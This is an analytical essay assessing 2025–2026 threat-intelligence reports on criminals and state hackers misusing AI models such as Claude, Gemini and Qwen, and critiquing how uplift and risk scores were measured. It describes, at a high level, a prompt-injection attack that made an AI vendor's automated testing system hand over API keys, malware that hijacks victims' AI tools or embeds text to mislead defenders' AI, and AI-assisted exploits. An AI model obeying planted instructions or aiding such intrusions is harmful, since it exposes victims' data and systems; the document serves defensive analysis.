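In the spring of 2026, one French speaker used Claude to attack political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic called the targets European. *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (Loupia, 2026) describes them as about forty organisations linked to the French far right, and Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) also identifies them as far-right in its title. The hacker's own tool was called fafsearch, and "faf" is French slang for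 a far-right activist.

The hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets, often through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress that let them create an administrator account without a password. They developed and debugged the exploit with Claude, tested it in a lab, and used it successfully on at least four websites. These real break-ins are firmer evidence that Claude can help someone exploit a new flaw than GTG-10007's list of possible findings is. Anthropic did not say whether the hacker or Claude first spotted the flaw.

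The hacker's agents studied the targets before and after each break-in, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. In one attack, they repeatedly used a campaign management platform's search function to take about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In total, the hacker stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including information about party donors and members and student applications, some from minors. The hacker then used Claude to build fafsearch, a dark web site that combined this material with tens of millions of rows from other leaks. Visitors could look up people connected to the political movement by name.

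Claude may not have been the only AI involved. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, reported that what appears to be the same hacker had also used at least one Chinese model to collect and sort the data. Anthropic's logs would cover only part of that work. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and the hacker switched between them to blend in with the keys' real owners.

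GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, wanted better AI as well as free AI. The criminal planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system followed them and handed over its API keys. The criminal then used the same approach on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. They tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. This suggests that at least one criminal thought a stronger model was worth considerable effort, which is relevant to how much their existing models were limiting them.

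### Uplift without a comparison

Anthropic described uplift in these cases but did not measure it, since it gave figures only for attacks with AI. It wrote that such campaigns would have needed "many skilled operators" a year earlier, but did not say how many or how it reached that view.

Anthropic reports that criminals using Claude took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, but this figure does not show how much time Claude saved them. If they would have needed 30 hours without it, Claude made the attack ten times as fast and gave the victim over a day less to notice it. But if an experienced member of ShinyHunters could have done it in four hours with existing scripts, Claude saved one hour.

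ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts of data, so Anthropic could have compared how long a typical break-in took before and after the group's affiliates started using AI. In the Russian case, Microsoft wrote that Midnight Blizzard had been abusing the same Microsoft sign-in process since August 2024, and that the technique did not appear fundamentally new. An investigator could have compared how many accounts the group took over in a month in 2025 and in a month in 2026. This would be an imperfect measure, since the group may also have hired people or changed its priorities.

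Anthropic's cases are good evidence that AI helps attackers operate at a larger scale. Within a few months, one person got into 14 organisations, stole their data, organised it and built a platform to search it. Some individuals could do this without AI, but they would have much less time for each target. The evidence that AI helps attackers carry out more difficult attacks is weaker, because Anthropic rarely explained which obstacles they could not have overcome without it.

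More automated operations did not always do more harm. Anthropic noted that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. An operation that runs by itself for days may only collect public documents, as GTG-10007's scheduled agents did.

### Do attackers still need skill?

Anthropic titled one of its findings "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It supported this with the cases of the political hacker, the criminals and the Russian spies, all of whom ran campaigns against many victims. It later wrote that the main difference between state and non-state attackers was now intent, and that readers should assume these capabilities are available to anyone motivated to use them.

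The cases are better evidence that AI lets a few people do work that once took many than that it lets beginners do that work. The Russian operators probably work for, or alongside, one of the world's most experienced hacking groups. ShinyHunters was successful before it used Claude. One of the students in Changsha had done an internship at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

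The political hacker is the best candidate for an unsophisticated attacker who became a sophisticated one. Anthropic wrote that AI was turning "low-level" political hackers into "advanced persistent threats", but it did not say what this person could do before using Claude. The hacker had their own scanning tool, written in the programming language Rust. Claude may have written all of it, which would make the claim impressive, or the hacker may have been a good programmer who wanted to work faster.

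The ShinyHunters affiliates offer some support for Anthropic's view. Anthropic wrote that operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from, and left the details to Claude. One also exposed their own server's address and several of their passwords, which a careful professional would avoid. But, as with the ransomware seller of 2025, leaving the work to Claude doesn't prove that the operators didn't understand it.

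Anthropic's use of "sophisticated" is also open to question. It acknowledged that the attacks relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covers the hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which is a fair reading. The sophistication of most of these campaigns lay in how many things they did at once, which agents are good at.

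Anthropic also selected the cases for being notable. A report on the most notable cases could look the same whether four of 1,000 beginners succeeded in hacking companies with Claude or four of five did, but only the second result would mean that attackers no longer need skill. Anthropic's statement that a majority of the operations relied on AI to execute or coordinate attacks has the same limitation, since it covers a handful of operations that Anthropic chose partly because they were novel.

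### Reactions

Martin reported that security experts had largely applauded the report, a much warmer reception than Anthropic's November 2025 report received. The indicators of compromise probably helped, since their absence was the most common complaint about the earlier report. Martin also considered the new report more detailed than similar ones from OpenAI, but noted that Anthropic had given no broader figures on how much misuse it was detecting.

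David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat disruption team and now works on security at Google, agreed with Anthropic that AI was lowering the barrier to entry. He compared it to commercial spyware, which gave customers capabilities they could never have built themselves. He was more worried about the press, which he expected to blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote.

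Some coverage made the hacking claims sound stronger than the evidence. CyberScoop's opening sentence attributed to Anthropic the claim that AI had "removed the skill advantage" that once set state hackers apart. Both CyberScoop and The Next Web described the flaw-finding operation as the work of two undergraduates, although Anthropic had written that two of several operators were students. Readers of either article could easily think that two amateurs had done work that used to require an intelligence agency.

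Other journalists were less alarmed by the hacking than by the rest of the report. The five cases that Basu (2026) picked out in *Anthropic report* included missile software in Yemen and phone surveillance in Mali, but no hacking operations. Basu also wrote that AI developers were becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies", because misuse of their models can show them new threats early.

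## Anthropic's count of techniques across 832 banned accounts

Case studies of a few notable hackers can't show what most malicious users do with a model. In June 2026, three months before its long report on GTG-20006 and the others, Anthropic published figures on 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) concluded that attackers had started to use Claude in riskier ways, and that an attacker's technical skill had become a poor guide to how dangerous they were.

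### From account logs to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated detection and its own investigations, and banned them between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but the study includes only accounts for which it had enough detail about what the user had done.

Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity. The researchers then matched the attack methods in each summary to entries in version 18 of ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 tactics (goals such as getting into a network) and hundreds of techniques (ways to reach those goals, such as phishing). This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

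An observation is almost certainly one account using one technique any number of times, because the accounts average 16.7 observations each and the median account used 16 different techniques. A hacker who scanned ten thousand computers would therefore add one observation, the same as a hacker who scanned one.

The observations also mix different kinds of help. The mapping included both attackers who had Claude write code for a technique and attackers who had Claude carry it out, according to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by the telecoms company Verizon, which used most of the same data. Someone who has Claude write a password-stealing program and someone who has Claude steal passwords from a hospital can therefore have the same entry. An entry also doesn't show that Claude's help worked.

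Guru and colleagues treated each account as one actor, but some hackers go through many accounts, as the ScopeCreep developer did, and a group can share a single account.

### How the risk score works

The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points: how clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, whether other intelligence points to them, and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
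- Vulnerability, up to 35 points: how far the model can help with the harm the user wants, and how risky the product they use is. Claude Code and the API score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact, up to 30 points: the actual or potential consequences, judged by investigators and by Anthropic's safety classifiers.

"Vulnerability" is a confusing name, because it refers to what Claude can contribute and not to weaknesses in the victim's systems.

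Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead. Two invented users illustrate the difference. One has Claude write working malware but has no known victim. The other is a less capable thief who gets modest help from Claude and steals a small company's data. Multiplying the parts means taking the fraction of available points in each, multiplying the three fractions and scaling the result to 100.

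| | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writer, no victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Thief with one small victim | 14 | 14 | 15 | 43 | 8 |

Multiplying the scores makes the malware writer look harmless, while adding them makes the writer look like the more worrying of the two. Adding is better for a company that wants to catch people before they attack anyone. In practice, the malware writer would probably also get some impact points, because impact includes potential harm.

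The researchers acknowledged that, because of this choice, the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can reach 70 points without a single victim. Rising scores therefore mean that the accounts worry Anthropic more, and the scores could rise without any increase in successful attacks.

### What the accounts used Claude for

Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware. Almost 65 percent used it to disguise files or code so that security software would miss them, and about 55 percent used it to disable or get around security tools. In all, 84 percent sought some kind of help avoiding detection.

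Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Lateral movement made up 0.7 percent of all observations. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude with standard methods of logging in to other machines remotely. Attacks on cloud systems were also less common in the data than in real intrusions.

Four in five of the accounts had used Claude Code, but most of these users seem to have used it mainly to write code. This fits earlier surveys of chatbot users. As in those surveys, refusals and work done outside Claude may have lowered the figure for lateral movement, and many of the users may never have got into a network.

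Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. This isn't surprising, since investigators award impact points for real consequences, and someone moving through a victim's network has already caused some.

### Why skill and number of techniques predicted little

Security teams often judge attackers by their skill and the number of techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that neither was closely related to the risk score. The skill grade had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Each therefore accounts for only about 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk.

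Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It concludes that AI can now carry out work inside networks for less sophisticated attackers.

This reading is plausible, but there are others. Claude graded skill from what users typed, and an expert who types lazily may look like a beginner. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in Claude's grades were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.28. The choice of accounts may also have hidden part of the link, because a beginner who gave up after two clumsy questions would not have left enough detail to be included.

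The skill grades of the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement would be more direct evidence. If many of those accounts belonged to beginners, Anthropic's conclusion would be much stronger. The researchers wrote that more low- and mid-skill users were turning to Claude for live operations, but gave no figure.

Accounts that used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk, even though the score gives extra points for the API and for coding agents. Either the extra points are few, or chat users scored higher on something else.

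### A perfect score with 30 techniques

GTG-1002, the group behind the largely automated espionage campaign of 2025, scored 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffolding. Counting techniques doesn't capture this, because an account gets one entry for password theft whether the user asked Claude to explain it or built a system in which Claude stole passwords and used them to reach the next machine. The score partly reflects it, though. GTG-1002 could earn points in all three parts because it had clear malicious intent and suspected state backing, used an agent that could act by itself, and broke into real organisations.

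If the parts simply add up, a score of 100 also requires full marks for skill. GTG-1002 therefore shows that the number of techniques is a poor measure of danger, but not that an unskilled attacker could be equally dangerous. Because 100 is the highest possible score, a campaign that broke into all 30 of its targets could not have scored higher than GTG-1002, which broke into a handful.

The count of 30 depends partly on who mapped the campaign and what evidence they had. The critic djnn complained, in a post quoted by The Stack, that Anthropic's first report on the campaign did not map the attack to ATT&CK. MITRE later mapped it from Anthropic's public description. The resulting entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists 26 techniques, none of them for lateral movement. Guru and colleagues, who could draw on Anthropic's internal evidence, list two lateral movement techniques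 for the same group. If mapping from a less detailed description can omit the most telling technique of a well-documented campaign, it could also omit techniques used by the other banned accounts, which the researchers mapped from summaries.

ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, and Guru and colleagues asked for one. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists new techniques that involve AI. In April, before the study came out, MITRE had also split defence evasion, the study's largest category, into two tactics, so a repeat of the study with the current version would not be directly comparable.

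### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

The gap of 22.6 percentage points is too large to be chance. If each half contained 416 accounts, random variation would typically move the gap by no more than about 7 points in either direction. It is harder to tell whether the hackers changed or Anthropic's sample and scores did.

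Verizon reported that less than 1 percent of the 793 accounts it received, at most seven, were rated high or critical. If Anthropic used the same scale for both publications, almost all of the rise came from accounts crossing the line between low and medium. Guru and colleagues did not say where that line is. If the scores followed a bell curve with about two thirds of them within 10 points of the average, an increase of less than 6 points in the average score would be enough to produce the whole rise.

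The score could have risen 6 points for many reasons. More users may have switched from chat to Claude Code, as Klein described, and Claude Code use is scored as riskier. Anthropic also released better models during the year, and the score includes what the model can contribute. Points gained from better models would reflect a real change in Claude rather than in the hackers. Chat and Claude Code users had similar scores, which counts somewhat against the switch to Claude Code as an explanation, but the researchers compared the two groups over the whole year and did not publish the comparison for each half.

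Better detection could also have changed the sample. Suppose that 1,000 malicious accounts were active in each half, and that 335 of them were medium risk or higher both times. If Anthropic gathered enough detail on a fifth of each group in the first half, its sample would have had 67 riskier accounts out of 200, or 33.5 percent. If new detection tools in the second half gave it enough detail on about half of the riskier accounts (170) but still only a fifth of the others (133), the share would have risen to 56.1 percent even though the hackers had not changed.

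Detection could explain the entire rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is a large but plausible improvement. In August 2025, around the middle of the study period, Anthropic announced the classifier it had built in response to GTG-2002. Since the classifiers also feed into the score, a new one could both bring an account into the sample and raise its rating. Coding agents also leave fuller logs than chats do, so accounts involved in real break-ins may have become easier to document.

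Guru and colleagues acknowledged that improved detection may have contributed, but said that users were also asking for different things. Use of Claude for listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9 percent and for automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while use for developing tools fell by 12 percent and for phishing by 8.6 percent. They wrote that the techniques that became more common imply that the attacker is already inside a network.

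This is weaker support than it seems because the figures come from the same accounts, so a change in which accounts Anthropic caught would also change the mix of techniques. The mapping also included code written for a technique, so a program for automated data theft could be counted even if nobody ever ran it on a victim's computer. The researchers called the shift "subtle". The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques barely changed. If the hackers' requests changed only slightly while their risk ratings rose sharply, something other than the choice of techniques probably drove much of the rise.

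The study also doesn't report how many accounts were in each half, or how many hacking accounts Anthropic banned but left out. Guru and colleagues wrote that the number of attackers using AI was growing, but they published only the share of risky accounts in each half. If many people who wanted simple malware moved to other models, the share of riskier users on Claude would rise without any increase in their number.

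The available counts are hard to interpret. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data, then added a twelfth month for its own study. That month added only 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 in the earlier months. Investigators may not have finished documenting the most recent bans, so the drop probably doesn't mean that hacking fell by almost half. It does suggest that the number of accounts depends a lot on how much work Anthropic has done on them.

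The company's figures for all bans vary even more. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and the company reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Those totals include bans for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. The increase doesn't show that misuse became 16 times as common in a year, because the company's rules, tools and number of users may all have changed. The same caution applies to trends among the 832 accounts.

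The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that the data probably underrepresents the most capable attackers, who may avoid Claude. The trend in the share of risky accounts could also reflect skilled hackers moving to Claude or away from it.

Finally, Anthropic designed the score, chose the weights, set the line between low and medium, and had its own model, Claude, grade part of it. The researchers tested one of these choices by removing the skill grade. The ranking of the 832 accounts stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.96), and the top six did not change. This is good evidence that Claude's grading of skill didn't determine the ranking. But it doesn't show that the trend would hold with different weights, or that the other parts of the score meant the same thing in March 2026 as they had a year earlier.

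Anthropic could test the trend without revealing anything useful to attackers by rescoring a random sample of accounts from each half with the same classifiers and version of Claude, then publishing the three parts of the score separately. If most of the rise came from vulnerability points, better models and tools probably caused it. If it came from impact points, more of the accounts would have been doing real damage or coming close to it.

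### What Verizon did with the data

Verizon's annual report is one of the best-known studies of security breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, with data from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon had been sceptical that AI was making a measurable difference to attacks, and it requested data from Anthropic to compare what attackers asked Claude for with what happened to victims.

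Of the techniques for gaining first access in Anthropic's data, 44 percent were phishing and 32 percent were exploiting software flaws. In Verizon's own data, phishing's share of breaches had barely changed for years. Verizon suggested that AI might not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it might be helping fraudsters who target individuals, whom its report doesn't cover. This comparison is useful because nothing else in either publication compares the accounts with independent evidence from victims. But it is a rough test, because if AI helped attackers equally with every way in, the number of breaches would rise while phishing's share stayed the same.

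In Verizon's data, the exploitation of software flaws rose sharply to 31 percent of breaches, becoming the most common way attackers got in. Mishcon de Reya put the previous year's figure at 20 percent and treated the increase as support for Anthropic's findings. Verizon called the use of AI for such exploits concerning, but its data also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the most critical flaws, down from 38 percent a year before, and the typical organisation had 50 percent more of them to fix. Verizon did not show that the people who exploited these flaws had used Claude.

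To test whether attackers were using AI to do unusual things, Verizon then counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program or tool. Most of the attackers were therefore asking for help with methods that defenders had seen many times.

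This is good evidence that the accounts relied on familiar methods, but weak evidence of how difficult each piece of work was. Using Claude to exploit a newly discovered flaw in a public website gets the same catalogue entry as using it to exploit a ten-year-old flaw. Verizon also noted that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue, so the test could not detect a completely new kind of attack.

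Verizon concluded that AI's main impact was "currently operational", meaning that it automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. Organisations needed to respond faster but did not need to reinvent their defences. Anthropic put more weight on the growing risk. The two conclusions are compatible, since an attacker can become more dangerous by using old methods faster and against more victims. Verizon's conclusion requires weaker assumptions about the data, because it depends mainly on which techniques appeared across the whole year and not on whether Anthropic scored and selected accounts consistently.

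Verizon's report also warns that its assessment might be obsolete by publication. Its data from Anthropic ended in February 2026, and by April Verizon was adding notes about new models that could find and exploit software flaws.

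## Malware and exploits that bear traces of AI

Anthropic's count of techniques and its case studies start with what hackers typed into Claude. Google's analysts often start instead with a program they recovered from a victim, a criminal's server or VirusTotal.

How much analysts can learn about AI from a program depends on how the hacker used AI. Some malware contacts a language model while it is running. Its code usually contains the request and the model's address, so analysts can be sure that it uses AI and can often tell whose. Other programs have no link to a model, but something about the code suggests that a model wrote it, and analysts have to judge from its style.

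### Five programs from 2025

In its November 2025 report, Google listed five programs that it described as malware "with novel AI capabilities":

| Program | What it uses a model for | Whose model | Google's view of its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus software | Google's Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents and system details | Alibaba's Qwen, through Hugging Face | Seen in operations |
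| QUIETVAULT | Searching the victim's computer for more passwords and keys | Whatever AI tools the victim has installed | Seen in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Nothing, but it contains text meant to mislead defenders' AI | None | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing small programs that search, copy and encrypt files | An open model from OpenAI | Experimental |

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was designed to rewrite itself. Its author included a key for Gemini and a module called "Thinking Robot" that regularly requested new code for evading antivirus software. But the author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code, and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google judged that the program could not break into anyone's computer in its current state. It did not link PROMPTFLUX to a known group, though the file names looked like the work of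 financially motivated criminals.

One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. Google did not report whether the rewritten versions worked. The design is fragile because any rewrite could break the program. If one in 20 did, only about 29 percent of copies would still work after a day.

APT28, the Russian military intelligence group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, whose computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it under the name LAMEHUG. The malware looks like an image generator. While the user tries it out, it has the language model Qwen write commands in the background, runs them and sends the results to the hackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

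The AI's contribution was small. The commands, which an ordinary administrator could write in a few minutes, gathered information about the computer and its network and copied documents from the user's folders. Leaving the commands out of the program may have made it look less suspicious to security software. But it also added new ways to fail, because PROMPTSTEAL ran Qwen's answers without checking them and probably depended on stolen Hugging Face tokens, which the company could cancel. Google later saw new samples that were harder to analyse, so the group evidently thought the idea was worth developing. The case is good evidence of a state group's interest in AI but weak evidence of uplift, and Google did not say how many victims there were.

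QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to share code. It also looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search for other secrets, then publishes what it finds in a public GitHub repository. An AI developer would have trouble noticing this in its logs, which would show a programmer's account asking a coding assistant to search that programmer's files. The hacker needs no account of their own that the developer could ban.

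FRUITSHELL is a publicly available program for controlling a computer remotely. Google included it in its threat intelligence reporting because it contains text intended to get past security products that use language models. Attackers get no help from a model when they use this text.

Researchers at New York University built PROMPTLOCK as a research prototype to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack, and the security firm ESET found samples of it in August 2025. Google's table lists it as a proof of concept but does not mention the university. PROMPTLOCK is probably the university experiment that CyberScoop mentioned in its article on GTG-1002, so a list that includes both that experiment and PROMPTLOCK as AI malware found "in the wild" would count one project twice.

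The number of cases therefore depends on what is being counted. Google found five programs connected with AI. Four came from outside a university, and three of those had turned up in real operations. Attackers had used two programs that called a language model on victims, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT. PROMPTLOCK, the university program, is evidence about capability but not about criminals. It may be better evidence about capability than the others, because its makers set out to test what a model could do.

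### Weak malware and strong headlines

In the summary of its report, Google wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Its table supports this for only some of the programs. Google's first example was PROMPTFLUX, which could not attack anyone yet. Joyce wrote more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, and Google (2025) also used the word "experimenting" in a shorter post. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) was less cautious, even though the author of the only program on the list designed to evolve by itself had turned that function off.

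Ars Technica, in the article that also criticised Anthropic's ransomware story, reported that the five programs were easy to detect and failed to work. PROMPTFLUX did fail to work, but the description is wrong for the group as a whole, because Google had seen three of the five used in operations.

The point about detection is stronger, because malware that depends on an outside model has to contact it, and a computer in an accounts department that starts sending requests to Hugging Face stands out. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL also carried their requests inside the program, where security software can look for them. The company that runs the model can cancel the API key the malware uses, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX.

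But the poor quality of malware reflects its developers more than the abilities of AI. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google had already replaced with better ones, and PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen for an easy task. Neither was a test of the limits of the best models of 2025. Google did not claim otherwise. It called this kind of malware "still nascent" and wrote that it was only starting to see it.

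### HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY

In its February 2026 report, Google described another experimental program, HONESTCUE. It gets Gemini to write code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware, then runs that code in memory so that it leaves no file on the disk. All the samples on VirusTotal came from one submitter and differed only slightly, which suggests someone was testing them against antivirus products. Google concluded that a single person or a small group with limited technical skill was probably behind it.

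Google noted that HONESTCUE's request to Gemini was not malicious in itself and, without the context, was unlikely to be considered malicious. Software updaters routinely download and run files. A model whose safeguards stop it from writing malware may therefore still write a harmless-looking part of it, as ChatGPT did for the Russian-speaking developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report. Unlike that developer, HONESTCUE makes the request automatically. Google still wrote that it had not seen experimental techniques of this kind bring "revolutionary paradigm shifts".

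PROMPTSPY, which ESET discovered and Google analysed in its May 2026 report, is a backdoor for Android phones, a hidden program that lets someone else control the device. Malware that taps at fixed points on the screen fails on many phones because menus and buttons vary from one phone to another. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. The malware then performs the gesture.

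Early public reports described PROMPTSPY using Gemini for one task, pinning the malicious app to the phone's list of recent apps so that it would keep running. Google found that the goal was not fixed in the program, so PROMPTSPY could probably perform many other tasks in the same way. It was also better protected than the malware of 2025. Its operators could replace its Gemini keys and servers remotely, so cancelling one key would not necessarily stop it.

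Google's statement that such malware could act without human supervision describes what PROMPTSPY's design allows. Most of the alarming features in Google's account don't involve AI. For instance, the malware could replay a victim's unlock pattern and place an invisible layer over the uninstall button so that pressing it did nothing. Google gave no number of infected phones and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store. PROMPTSPY is better evidence than PROMPTSTEAL that a model can add something useful to malware, but it is hard to know how much harm it did.

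### A zero-day from a criminal group

Google's May 2026 report also described the exploit that the company believed was developed with AI. It targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use the exploit against many organisations at once. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop that those responsible had a strong record of mass attacks.

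The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. The tool's developers had written an exception into their code based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. An attacker with a valid username and password could use this exception to skip the second check. The flaw is less serious than one that lets in anybody, but criminals have plenty of stolen passwords, and two-factor authentication is meant to stop them from using those passwords to log in.

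Google told the tool's makers about the flaw, and they fixed it. Google wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' implementation errors had probably also interfered with successful use. The article calls the exploit "working" in its headline but doesn't say what the errors were, so it's unclear how well the exploit worked. Notebookcheck also reported the errors and quoted The Register's description of the case as part of a "clumsy early phase".

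Google did not name the tool or the criminals. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google also withheld how it found the exploit, so outsiders can't look up the flaw or test how hard it would have been to find.

News stories and commentary conflated three claims about the exploit: that AI wrote the code, that AI found the flaw, and that a person could not have done the same. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

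### Who wrote the exploit, and who found the flaw

Google had good evidence that a model had written the code. The script had detailed help menus, neat textbook formatting and many comments explaining each part at a beginner's level, which criminals rarely write for their own attack tools.

The script also contained a severity score that Google called hallucinated. Security experts rate flaws from 0 to 10 under a public standard called CVSS and normally publish the score when they announce the flaw. Nobody had announced this one, so it had no official score. A person could have estimated one but would have had little reason to put it in an attack tool, whereas a model trained on thousands of published exploits might add a score by imitating them.

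The clues show that a model probably produced the final text of the script, but they are weaker evidence that the model planned the attack. A hacker could have written a rough version and had a model tidy and annotate it, and the result would look much the same.

Google's position on whether AI found the flaw is less clear. Google said in its report that it had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to support both "the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw (turning it into a usable attack). CyberScoop reported the same day that Google had "yet to determine" whether AI had discovered it. Google may have meant by "support" that AI helped with the search, without knowing whether the model or a person made the decisive observation.

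The clues in the script don't show whether AI found the flaw, because a model can write an exploit for a flaw that somebody else describes to it. Google's argument for AI's role in the discovery seems to rest on the type of flaw. Automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it crashes, tend to miss a line of code that works as written but undermines the purpose of the rest. Google wrote that leading language models are good at noticing such contradictions because they can follow what the developer was trying to do.

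The type of flaw is much weaker evidence of AI's involvement than the writing in the script, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI found the flaw, and that flaws of this type are twice as common among AI's discoveries as among people's. Seeing the type of flaw should raise the estimate to about 46 percent. Now suppose the analyst initially thinks a person and a model are equally likely to have written the script, and that teaching notes with a made-up score are 50 times as common in models' scripts as in people's. Seeing such notes should raise the estimated chance that a model wrote the script to about 98 percent.

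The press mostly left out this distinction. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) opened by saying that criminals had used AI "to discover and weaponize" the flaw, but later described groups that had worked together to identify it and then used AI-assisted code. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a blog post by a security engineer, attributed a real discovery to the model and the clumsy exploit to the criminals. That may be what happened, but the post is most confident about the model's role in the discovery, for which there is the least evidence.

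Google's report does not suggest that finding the flaw required AI. It compared language models with automatic scanners, which can miss errors of logic that human experts find by reading code. Unmitigated Risk wrote that the work had "previously required a competent human auditor", which means that a competent auditor could do it. These criminals were experienced and presumably had money, so they could probably have hired one. If AI did find the flaw, the uplift was in cost and time, and Google estimated neither.

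What the case shows about capability also depends on which model the criminals used. Google did not believe they had used Gemini, and CyberScoop reported that Google was also confident they had not used Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line for cyber work. Google can search its own records for Gemini use, but CyberScoop did not explain how Google ruled out Mythos. If Google is right about both, a model that was easier to get, and perhaps weaker, was good enough for this job. But knowing that an unnamed model can do at least this much is of little use to a developer that wants to compare its own model with a capability threshold.

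In the same report, Google could read the prompts of state hackers in APT45, a North Korean group. The group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked, which Google thought would be impractical without AI. But Google did not have the finished attack code or tie this work to a particular attack, whereas it had the criminals' code but not their prompts.

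Unmitigated Risk gave a good explanation of why APT45 might work this way. A model that is often wrong is still useful if attempts take little effort and somebody can check the results. If one attempt in 50 produced a working exploit, 1,000 attempts would produce about 20. The failure rate matters much less to an attacker with an automatic test than to a programmer who has to read every answer.

### Traces that a careful hacker can remove

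Analysts found similar traces in two programs that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM contain large amounts of unrelated code, apparently to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer's clock is set to daylight saving time. CANFAIL contains comments marking certain sections of its code as unused. Someone writing filler by hand to hide malware would be unlikely to label it, so Google concluded that the hackers had probably asked a model for filler and kept its explanations.

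This is fairly convincing evidence that AI wrote the filler, but it reveals little about the malicious part, which a person may have written. Padding malware with harmless code is also an old technique, and AI mainly makes it easier to produce padding that looks sensible.

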